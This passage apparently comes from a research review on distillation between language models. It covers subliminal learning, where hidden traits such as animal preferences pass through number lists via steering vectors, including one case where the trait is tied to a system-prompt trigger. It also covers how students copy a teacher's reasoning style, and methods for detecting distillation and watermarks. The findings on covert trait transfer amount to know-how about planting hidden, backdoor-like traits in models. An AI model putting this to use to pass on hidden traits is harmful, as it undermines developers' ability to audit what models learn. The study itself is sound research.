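Every condition had far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer between different models is real, but it is weak. The medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, and these were the majority in most cross-model conditions, so the typical gain must be smaller than the medians. A few teacher-student pairs did much better. For example, one Pythia student gained 61 points from a teacher with a different random start and data order. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

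Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers mattered. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers. Then they took lists from the untuned model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbors. Students trained on these artificial lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A good part of Pythia's hidden signal was therefore just a slight excess of certain numbers. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in larger chat models.

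A student doesn't always pick up a trait more strongly when it starts from the teacher's exact parameters. Teachers made from an early version of Pythia passed their preference to later versions more strongly than to a student made from that same early version. Tang and colleagues concluded that sending a trait and receiving one are separate abilities that develop at different points in pretraining. They predicted transfer between pairs of versions very well by multiplying one number for the teacher by another for the student and correcting for how close the versions were.

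Transfer between models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from sampled numbers. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the signal was less hidden in these probabilities. Although the training text mentioned no animals, words related to the teacher's favorite were among its ten most likely next tokens over 100 times as often as they were for the untuned model. When the researchers trained on the top ten tokens and left out animal names, transfer dropped sharply within one model, and almost none remained from a Pythia model to one more than twice its size.

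Ordinary prose also carries traits between models more readily than numbers do. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that preferences could pass between model families through everyday answers, even after the researchers filtered out references to the preferred subject. But prose leaves more room for hints, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that later work found subtle traces of the preference in this data, which people and language models could often identify. Such transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from faint clues, which would not require a signal that only one model can detect.

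### A single direction

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on steering vectors, of how a student model can pick up a preference for cats from training on numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction, such as toward talking about cats.

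Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity. Writing *h* for that activity, the average shift over many prompts *x* is

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

The shift in activity that makes the model more likely to mention cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks. The effect on numbers is an accident of how that particular model works. A student model trained on the numbers can match them a little better by shifting its own activity the same way. When someone later asks the student about its favorite animal, the same shift makes it say "cat".

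Blank and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4b. As the student trained on numbers, the change in its activity lined up more and more closely with the teacher's vector. They then checked whether the vectors were sufficient and necessary, at both ends of the process:

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, sufficient? | Generated numbers with the vector and no cat instruction | The student acquired the trait |
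| Teacher, necessary? | Kept the cat instruction but removed the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers | Nearly all of the transfer disappeared |
| Student, sufficient? | Added the student's learned vector to the original model, without finetuning | The original model showed the trait significantly more often |
| Student, necessary? | Undid the student's change along that one direction | More than half of the trait disappeared |

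The evidence is stronger for the teacher than for the student. In Qwen, adding the student's vector didn't fully reproduce the effect of finetuning, and undoing it didn't fully remove that effect. Blank and colleagues therefore call the vector the main mechanism but not the only one.

The account also predicts which traits should transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that students learned from numbers tended to be those whose vectors worked well when added directly to Qwen (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated preferences, and those preferences didn't transfer. Students could also learn random vectors, but they gained no recognizable trait because a random direction doesn't represent anything.

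This may also be why numbers transfer traits so poorly between models. Two models may both have a direction for cats, but those directions need not make the same numbers more likely. Adding a model's own vector helped it predict numbers it had written under the matching instruction, but adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Of the three theories of disproportionate effects, surprise explains these results least well. The teacher is the student's own model with an extra instruction, so its numbers should be hardly more surprising to the student than numbers the student would write itself. The theory that constant features are easy to learn fits much better, because training on each list shifts the student slightly in the same direction while the particular numbers vary. The persona theory also fits, because the lists come from the student's own model playing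 a cat lover. On average, they are more probable under that persona than under an ordinary assistant, which makes them evidence about the speaker that only this model can use.

### Whether it depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments trained only a LoRA add-on. For each weight matrix *W*₀ of the original network, the finetuned version is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices, α is a scaling factor and the rank *r* is the number of independent directions in which the add-on can change the matrix. Full finetuning has no such limit.

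In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists at different LoRA ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and absent with full finetuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full finetuning, in three models. They argued that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the update for each parameter separately. They found that with plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients drown out the faint signal. Nief and colleagues had got transfer with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce it.

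Feng and colleagues resolved much of this in November 2026. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although the lowest ranks need a larger one. Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully finetuned student.

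With 500,000 different lists, full finetuning and every LoRA rank tested transferred the preference strongly. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800. With a much larger learning rate, plain gradient descent also worked on 100,000 different lists, but not on 10,000 repeated ones. Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model using full finetuning and plain gradient descent together. So transfer requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer, though both make it much easier to produce.

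Feng and colleagues suggest that the common factor is regularization, meaning anything that pushes training toward simpler solutions. A student can fit its lists by memorizing each one or by making one small shift that explains all of them slightly better. A rank-1 add-on has little capacity to memorize, and a larger set of lists is harder to memorize, so both favor the shift. Adding an explicit penalty on large changes also strengthened transfer, as expected if this explanation is right. A rank-256 student barely learned the preference from 10,000 lists without the penalty, but learned it about as well as a rank-8 student with it.

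This is a problem for developers, who might expect that limiting how far a model can change would also limit what it picks up by accident. However, the reported rates are closer to a best case for transfer than to a typical training run, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait in each setting, excluding runs whose answers became incoherent. They also expect more complex traits to need higher ranks.

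The effect can also depend on the system prompt used in training, which then acts as a trigger for the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student under Qwen's standard system prompt on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. With a LoRA add-on of rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals under that prompt, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. When they trained under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the highest rates were 97.9% under that prompt and 1.0% under Qwen's own. Switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the standard prompt removed most of the effect.

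### A faint signal in every example

In nearly all of these experiments, the biased teacher wrote every training example, though no single example showed the trait. The experiments therefore show that a very faint signal can be enough to pass on a trait when it is present throughout the data, but not that a small share of such data would be enough.

The difference matters because faint signals are easy to dilute. Suppose loving owls makes a teacher choose the number 285 in 1.1% of cases instead of 1%. Nobody could notice this in a single list, but among 100,000 numbers, 285 would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, an excess about three times the usual random variation. If the biased teacher wrote only 2% of the lists and clean lists made up the rest, the expected count would be 1,002, and it would take 2,500 times as many numbers to make the excess equally clear. A real student can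 combine small shifts in many numbers, but mixing in clean lists weakens each shift in the same way.

Few experiments have varied the dose. When Draganov and colleagues mixed clean answers into their prose data, transfer depended on the share of answers from the biased teacher, not on their number. Clean data also nearly stopped subliminal transfer in the earlier experiment without a trigger. Backdoors with an obvious trigger, by contrast, depended mostly on the number of examples.

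A small number of examples can pass on a trait if each one carries more information. When Tang and colleagues trained student models on the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. But the biased teacher still supplied the probabilities for every token of every text.

A developer who takes all of a model's training answers from one related model is in roughly the same position as these students. If only 2% of the answers come from such a teacher, these experiments give little reason to expect a hidden trait to pass, unless something in the prompts marks that 2%. A user's name did this in the experiments where clean number lists strengthened a habit of answering in German.

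## What students copy from a teacher's writing and reasoning style

Much of what a student model copies from its teacher is visible in the teacher's answers, such as their phrasing, layout, and length, and whether the teacher checks its work. The student picks up this style easily, but often without the skill behind it. Traits that aren't visible in the answers transfer only under special conditions.

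### Confident answers with the wrong content

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and judged roughly 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good or better.

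But on tests of general knowledge, trivia and programming, the imitators scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. When asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, ChatGPT and the imitator both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. The imitator's list was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly right.

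The raters' scores leveled off quickly with more imitation data, as we would expect if a constant style is easier to learn than varied facts. But imitators could learn a skill when the data focused on it. After training on 6,000 trivia questions and answers written by ChatGPT, an imitator scored almost as well as ChatGPT on trivia.

Those students were weak, and newer ones learn much more. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K3 explain 40,000 chemical reactions and finetuned Qwen3-8B on the explanations. The student's accuracy at predicting a reaction's product rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. A stronger student trained on the same explanations became more accurate than Kimi K3. Students can therefore learn more than style from a teacher, though they still copy its style.

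### Second thoughts

Aneesh and colleagues also counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", which express doubt about earlier reasoning. Before training, the student, Qwen3-8B, used at least one in every answer. Only 11% of Kimi's explanations contained one, and after training on them the student used them in 13% of its answers, about 1.2 times the rate in the training data.

The researchers asked Kimi for concise explanations in a fixed format and showed it the correct product before it started writing. It therefore had little reason to change its mind, and it may not normally reason this way. The student learned to reason as if it had also seen the product in advance, although it hadn't, so this habit is probably an artifact of how the researchers prompted Kimi.

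The missing habit was also hard to bring back. When the researchers asked the student to consider alternatives, it used the phrases about 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve.

Other experiments also separate the words of careful reasoning from the reasoning itself. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes students trained on reasoning whose steps the researchers had shuffled. Their answers were at least as long as those of students trained on correctly ordered steps and had at least as many of the typical keywords, but were much less accurate. Factual errors in the training data did less harm than shuffled steps. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that reasoning with factual errors can still be good training data if its step-by-step structure is intact. In one example, the model started a product at the wrong term and got the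 wrong result, but it expanded and canceled the terms correctly.

A student can learn to leave out reasoning. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that finetuning a reasoning model on ordinary answers with no reasoning before them could make it stop producing proper reasoning, while its final answers still looked plausible.

### The strongest teacher and the weakest student

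*Learning to Learn from Context* found that the strongest of several teachers produced the weakest student. The student seems to have copied its teacher's short reasoning without the ability to reason well in so few words. Before training, the student model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, used a median of 3,026 reasoning tokens and scored 13.7% on CL-bench, which tests whether a model can apply rules and facts from a long document.

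| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's median reasoning, in tokens | Student's median reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |

Each student's reasoning was within 10% of the length of its teacher's. One task told the model to play a grumpy neighbor who is helping to install a doorbell and brushes off anything personal. The user had lost a screw and asked whether the neighbor had one at home. Both teachers, Kimi and Qwen, handled this correctly. Kimi's student reasoned for 155 tokens and answered the question as a practical one, missing that it was also personal. Qwen's student used 408 tokens to go through its instructions one by one, and identified the question as personal.

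That is a single chosen example, and the comparison has only three teachers. "Weakest" also means very little here, since Kimi's student trailed GLM's by a tenth of a point. The main question is why Qwen's student did better than GLM's but Kimi's did not. Qwen's student had the longest reasoning, but it also shared a developer with its teacher, so its advantage may have come from the answers being more familiar to it.

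A later stage of the same project partly supports the length explanation. The researchers continued training Qwen's student with reinforcement learning, and its score rose to 24.6% as its reasoning grew to about 10,500 tokens. When they penalized long reasoning, the reasoning shrank to about 4,000 tokens and the score was 20.9%. But length alone doesn't explain the scores, because a third version reasoned for about 14,400 tokens and scored only 22.8%.

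### Letting the student write the connecting words

If a teacher's style is what harms the student, replacing the style and keeping the rest should help. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* with a method called TESSY. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that is good at programming, and the student was Qwen3-8B.

To separate style from substance, they collected 100,000 pieces of reasoning from each model and had GPT-OSS mark every stylistic phrase, such as "Okay, let's see" or "wait". They used these labels to train two small classifiers that judge text token by token. The models then took turns writing each training answer:

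1. The student writes 20 tokens. A classifier finds the first token that is about the problem itself, and the program deletes everything from there on.
2. The teacher continues from that point for 20 tokens. The other classifier finds the first stylistic token, and the program again deletes the rest.
3. If there is nothing to delete, the same model keeps writing. Otherwise the other model takes over.
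4. Once the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer.

The student might write "Alternatively, here's an idea:" and the teacher would supply the idea. The teacher still wrote about 78% of the tokens.

Huang and colleagues produced answers to the same 80,000 programming questions in several ways and finetuned Qwen3-8B on each set. These are the resulting scores on three programming tests, in percent:

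| Who wrote the training answers | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.09 | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| Student (best of five attempts) | 54.55 | 26.06 | 18.32 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.50 | 19.26 | 14.22 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.33 | 21.39 | 14.01 |
| Half by the student, half by the teacher | 45.51 | 21.95 | 11.85 |
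| Teacher | 41.32 | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| TESSY | 62.87 | 36.69 | 25.43 |

Training on the teacher's answers lowered the student's score by 3.25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench-Pro, 10.02 on OJBench and nearly 14 on LiveCodeBench-V5. TESSY raised it by 11.34 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro (the abstract gives 11.25) and 6.68 on OJBench. TESSY's advantage over training on the teacher's own answers was largest with GPT-OSS as the teacher, at about 17 points on OJBench. It was 3.45 points with DeepSeek R1 and 1.07 with a larger Qwen model, whose style was presumably closest to the student's.

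Changing about a fifth of the tokens turned a large loss into a gain, but style may not be the whole reason. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per answer, the mixed writing process solved more OJBench problems than GPT-OSS did alone, apparently because the student's influence made the reasoning finish sooner. GPT-OSS did slightly better only with a limit of 64,000. TESSY's training answers were therefore probably shorter and more often complete, as well as more familiar to the student. The finetuned students also had a limit of 40,000 tokens, so one that had learned to reason at GPT-OSS's length might sometimes have reached the limit before finishing.

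Style alone doesn't easily explain two other rows of the table. The student's scores still fell when it wrote everything itself after seeing the teacher's answer. The worst score on LiveCodeBench-V5 came from training on the student's own reasoning followed by the teacher's final answer, although most of that text was presumably in the student's style.

A later method, *TraceForge* (2026), trains a model to write reasoning in the style of the student's model family. According to the paper, its comparisons don't isolate style from the other differences between training sets.

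### Chat data that lowers math scores

Experiments from May 2026 found similar losses in students trained on everyday chat. This makes it less likely that such losses generally come from learning a bad approach to programming, though that may be how GPT-OSS's answers harmed the student. The researchers finetuned several models on other models' answers to general prompts, then gave them 200 problems from each of four tests. Most students kept their scores on following instructions and on a multiple-choice exam that needs only a one-token answer. Some did much worse on competition and olympiad mathematics, where a model has to reason at length. The size of the loss varied a lot between pairs of teacher and student.

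Weak teachers can't fully explain why students got worse at mathematics, because Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial decline even when teacher and student were equally good.

Surprising text doesn't fully explain the damage either, since the student's perplexity on the teacher's answers correlated only weakly with it. Lists of three-digit numbers from another model had higher perplexity than chat answers, but training on them did much less harm.

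To test whether the training had damaged the students' abilities in general, the researchers trained them on an even mix of their own answers and the teacher's, labeled "mode A" and "mode B" respectively in the system prompt. Afterwards, the students did worse at mathematics only in mode B, whereas general damage would have shown up in both modes. With full finetuning instead of LoRA, the Qwen students gave the same result, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got worse in both modes.

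The losses were also easy to reverse. A little further training on chat answers the student had written before it was trained on the teacher's output usually restored most of its performance. A few everyday answers can't teach olympiad mathematics, so the ability must have survived. (The Llama model was again an exception after full finetuning, and recovered only partly.) The researchers tentatively suggest that the student struggled because it had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning, after reinforcement learning had taught it to solve problems in its own.

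*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reaches a compatible conclusion by measuring models' internal activity. Finetuning on another source's answers changed that activity and the models' output a great deal. Training models on their own output, by either supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning, carried over better to other subjects.

### Is surprise irrelevant?

A follow-up study, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), found a closer link between how surprising the training text was to the student model and how much worse the student scored afterward. The study had several models rewrite the same answers, finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on each version, and tested the resulting students on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored about 73% before training. Training on versions by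 GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its score to 57–60%, while versions by the student itself or a larger Qwen model left it at 67–69%.

Qwen3-32B's GPQA score fell from 70% to 48% after finetuning on 9,963 answers by Claude Opus about a philosophical theme. When the most surprising 5% of the tokens were left out of the loss, it fell only to 63.3%. So a small share of the tokens caused most of the drop, as the surprise account predicts.

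The two sets of results may be compatible. Number lists are surprising, but they contain no reasoning style for the student to copy. In ordinary answers, the most surprising tokens may often be those where the teacher's reasoning differs from the student's. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that their teachers differed in other ways besides how surprising they were.

*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that selecting reasoning steps to which the student already assigns high probability discards the teacher's most valuable ones, such as an unexpected way to break up a problem. It also found that the student's loss on the first part of a teacher's reasoning did not predict how well the student did after training.

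GPQA scores fell partly because the student left more questions without a final answer. When the researchers repeated the Claude experiment with full finetuning, the student gave a final answer to only 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before. Allowing longer answers would not have helped. The student was also less accurate on the questions it did finish. On a general-knowledge exam and on mathematics problems, however, the small Qwen3.5-4B students showed no clear loss in performance specific to another model's writing.

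### Mixing in the student's own answers

In most of these runs the teacher wrote every answer, so they can't show whether a small share of its writing would have a disproportionate effect. A few runs varied the share of answers the teacher wrote.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training a student on an even mix of student and teacher data did somewhat more than half the damage of training it on teacher data alone. If the harm were proportional, the student trained on the mix would score midway between those trained on all-student and all-teacher data. On OJBench, that midpoint is 13.5%, but the student scored 11.85%. It also fell about two points short of the midpoint on each of the other three programming tests. However, the all-student set contained only the best of five attempts, so the true midpoint might be a little lower.

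De la Fuente and Conmy got a very different result when they kept all 9,963 of Claude's answers and added 2,956 that Qwen3-32B had written itself, in response to general prompts. Claude still supplied 77% of the examples, but the student's GPQA score was 68.7%, almost back to the original 70%. It mattered who wrote the extra answers. In a single run that used Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts instead, the score was only 38.9%.

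The prompts may explain why the student's own answers protected it so much better in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment. Huang and colleagues' two models answered the same kind of programming question, so the student could not tell from the prompt whose style to use. In de la Fuente and Conmy's data, Claude's answers were all about one theme, while Qwen's covered general topics. The student could therefore learn to write like Claude on that theme and like itself elsewhere, much as it would if the two styles were explicitly labeled. If so, its reasoning might still be worse on questions related to the theme, but de la Fuente and Conmy did not test this.

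Length seems to follow the mixture more closely. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), a student with three billion parameters did best on average when long solutions made up a fifth of its training data. Students trained only on long solutions wrote 3,385 tokens on average, those trained only on short ones wrote 576, and those trained on a mixture wrote 1,249. If the mixture was the one with a fifth of long solutions, a proportional blend would give

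$$0.2 \times 3{,}385 + 0.8 \times 576 \approx 1{,}138$$

which is only about 9% below the actual length. The mixed student also kept some of the branching typical of long solutions, so it wasn't simply writing short answers most of the time and long ones occasionally. Small doses may not always be so harmless. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a little long reasoning.

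### When style gives away the answer

A smaller share of model-written text can do more harm than a larger one if it is confined to certain categories. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort customers' messages by what the customer wants, such as changing a booking. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the training messages for every category in one setup, and for only two categories in another, where people wrote the rest.

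The classifier's average F1 score on those two categories fell from 0.84 to 0.38, even though their training messages were synthetic both times. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed messages and false matches.

When every message is synthetic, the model's style appears in all the categories, so it doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. When people write most of the messages, the style identifies the two synthetic categories almost perfectly, and the classifier can rely on it instead of learning what the messages mean. A real customer whose message belongs in one of those two categories doesn't write like GPT-4.1-mini, so the classifier presumably puts the message in another category. The clean images in the digit experiment had a similar effect, because they made a white patch the only reliable clue to the label.

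More varied writing seems to help. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues told the model generating their training data to imitate different kinds of customers, including ones who write in slang, keywords or commands. When all the training data was synthetic, this raised the accuracy of a Llama-based classifier on a travel company's real messages from 66.0% to 75.1%. Varying only the topics raised it to 71.5%. For a smaller classifier, varied style raised accuracy from 63.4% to 66.2%, while varied topics lowered it to 59.5%.

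The experiment covered only this one task, with data from one model, but a chat assistant could have the same problem. If a developer has a model write all the harmful requests in a finetuning set but takes the harmless ones from real users, the assistant might learn to refuse requests that sound synthetic and comply with harmful ones that sound human.

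## Detecting inherited artifacts

If a student model copies the style of whoever wrote its training answers, its own answers may reveal the source. How much an investigator can establish depends on their access. An outsider usually has only the model's answers. If the model is open, anyone can also examine its weights (the trained parameters). The developer usually has the training data as well.

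### Telling models apart by their answers

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To find out which clues mattered, they altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

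| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as bold text and lists | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice is a strong clue, since shuffling the words barely reduced accuracy. GPT-4o favored "certainly" and "overall", for instance, while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". But the models must also differ in what they say, because most of the signal remained after the text was translated. Related models were harder to tell apart. Accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

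Student models inherit the differences between their teachers. Sun and colleagues finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama 3.1 and another on answers from Gemma 2. A classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time.

Identifying an unknown student's teacher is harder. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-2 on answers from each of five larger open models, then tried to match each student to its teacher. Two obvious tests failed because a student's answers were not reliably most similar to its own teacher's, and teachers did not reliably assign the lowest perplexity to their own students' text.

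Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a testament to patience" and "a tribute to teamwork" both become article, noun, preposition, noun. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' answers and trained a classifier to recognize each teacher by them. When they applied it to the students' answers, it picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on words scored 44% to 68%, so the gain from grammar was modest. (These figures come from the paper's table, and its text gives slightly different ones.) The method also assumes that the true teacher is one of the five candidates, which an outside investigator usually can't know.

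### Shared data that looks like inheritance

Similarity between two models doesn't show which one came first, or whether either learned from the other. Sun and colleagues measured similarity by leaving one model out of a classifier's training, then checking which of the others the classifier mistook it for. The classifier had to pick a model from its list even though the right one wasn't there. This method labeled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, which might suggest that Grok learned from ChatGPT. But it also labeled 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers as coming from Phi-4, a Microsoft model released months after GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have learned from Phi-4.

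Two models can also be similar because they were trained on text from the same source. Sun and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before finetuning but only 59.8% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that one model had been trained on the other's outputs, although neither had. Chatbot answers posted on the web can have the same effect when several developers train on them, and can also lead a model to give the wrong name for itself.

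### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An investigator can subtract some of this shared background by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how well both versions predict them. If ℓ is the average loss per token, the score for a candidate teacher is

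$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{earlier version}} - \ell_{\text{suspect}}$$

Suppose an earlier version of the suspect model had a loss of 1.2 on DeepSeek R1's answers and 0.7 on Llama's, and the suspect has losses of 0.8 and 0.6. The loss fell by 0.4 on R1's answers and by only 0.1 on Llama's, which points to R1 as the teacher. The suspect's losses alone would suggest Llama, because Llama's answers were already easier to predict.

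The researchers tested this on 19 students they had trained, with four candidate teachers each, and the score identified the right teacher every time. The suspect's loss alone identified the teacher for only 28.6% of the students taught by Llama 3.3, and for none of the others. The researchers also tested seven published models whose makers had openly used R1's answers. The score identified R1 from ten candidates for all seven, even though they didn't know the original training prompts.

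The signal appears early in training. When the researchers checked one student every 16 examples, the true teacher already ranked first after 32 examples. All 32 came from the teacher, however, so this doesn't show that 32 answers from a teacher would leave a detectable trace in a large mixed dataset.

The method is hard to apply in practice because the investigator needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text, which many commercial services don't reveal. It also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they identified the teacher for none of the seven published models. Many companies hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so the method may work worst for the companies most worried about distillation.

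Deciding whether any of the candidates is the teacher is also harder than picking the likeliest one. Rawat and colleagues count a model as distilled only if the top candidate beats the runner-up by a large enough margin on two sets of prompts. With this rule, they detected six of the seven published models and made no false accusations after removing R1 from the list of candidates. Among their own student models, they detected all 12 whose teachers wrote out their reasoning, but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3, which doesn't. When they set the margin without using any of a teacher's students and then removed that teacher from the list, they made false accusations against 5 of the 19 students.

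The results for models with undisclosed training are more tentative, and Rawat and colleagues call them preliminary. The best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was R1, which came out between QwQ-32B's preview version and its final release. R1's own best matches included QwQ's preview version and OpenAI's o1. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the top candidates were R1 and the QwQ preview, but the only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. If R1 and GPT-OSS both learned from o1, GPT-OSS would resemble R1 without having learned from it.

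The researchers also tested for unusual Unicode characters, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 use more often than other models do. They scored o1's answers with those characters intact and again with plain codes in their place. For four students of o1, the replacement raised the loss, relative to the earlier version of each model, by 0.057 to 0.073. For nine models with no known link to o1, the change was at most 0.037. For R1 it was 0.937, more than ten times as large as for o1's actual students. A gap that large suggests that something else affected the measurement, perhaps the use of a much older DeepSeek model as the reference.

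Another approach is to train comparison models. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train some models on the suspected teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. They identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, but tested only one teacher and one kind of suspect model. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares, sentence by sentence, how probable the student's reasoning is under different models. With two candidate teachers, this method could distinguish the real one from the false one "to some extent".

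### Watermarks

A company that expects others to copy its model can plant evidence in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. When a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally settles the choice. With the watermark, the number comes from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long passage match the key more often than expected by chance.

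A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint preference for the same choices. A 2024 test by Tom Sander and colleagues looks for these choices directly in the student's answers. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, use a more sensitive procedure:

1. Ask the suspect new questions on a subject it may have learned from the teacher, such as mathematics.
2. Have the teacher answer similar questions under its real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
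3. For each set of answers, calculate how training on them would change the parameters of a small model that hasn't seen the watermark.
4. Remove the directions of change that answers from unwatermarked models also produce, since these reflect the task and the language.
5. Rank all 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining direction matches the suspect's.

If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. The *p*-value is

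$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key}}{1{,}000}$$

so a suspect whose best match is the real key gets a *p*-value of 0.001.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models, starting from 24 different models, on mathematical reasoning generated by a watermarked teacher model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students that escaped detection had failed to learn the mathematics.

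These students had trained only on watermarked answers. When at most 10% of a set of 1,900 answers carried the watermark and the rest came from the same teacher without it, the test did no better than chance. It detected more than 90% of students once 75% of the answers were watermarked. A watermark, like a hidden preference for owls, is a faint signal that clean data easily masks. But unlike the owl preference, the watermark transferred better to students with higher LoRA ranks, and detection rose from 16% at rank 16 to 100% at rank 512. This may be because a watermark consists of many small preferences that depend on the preceding words, so a single shift in the student's activity can't reproduce it.

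Detection also depends on the subject of the prompts. With the three-token watermark and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 83% of a group of students when it used problems from the collection they had trained on, 10% when it used grade-school word problems, and 1% when it used ordinary chat. A student's developer can also weaken the signal, even without knowing it is there. After further finetuning on general reasoning, the test detected only 1% of students, even with the easier one-token watermark. Further reinforcement learning weakened the signal much less.

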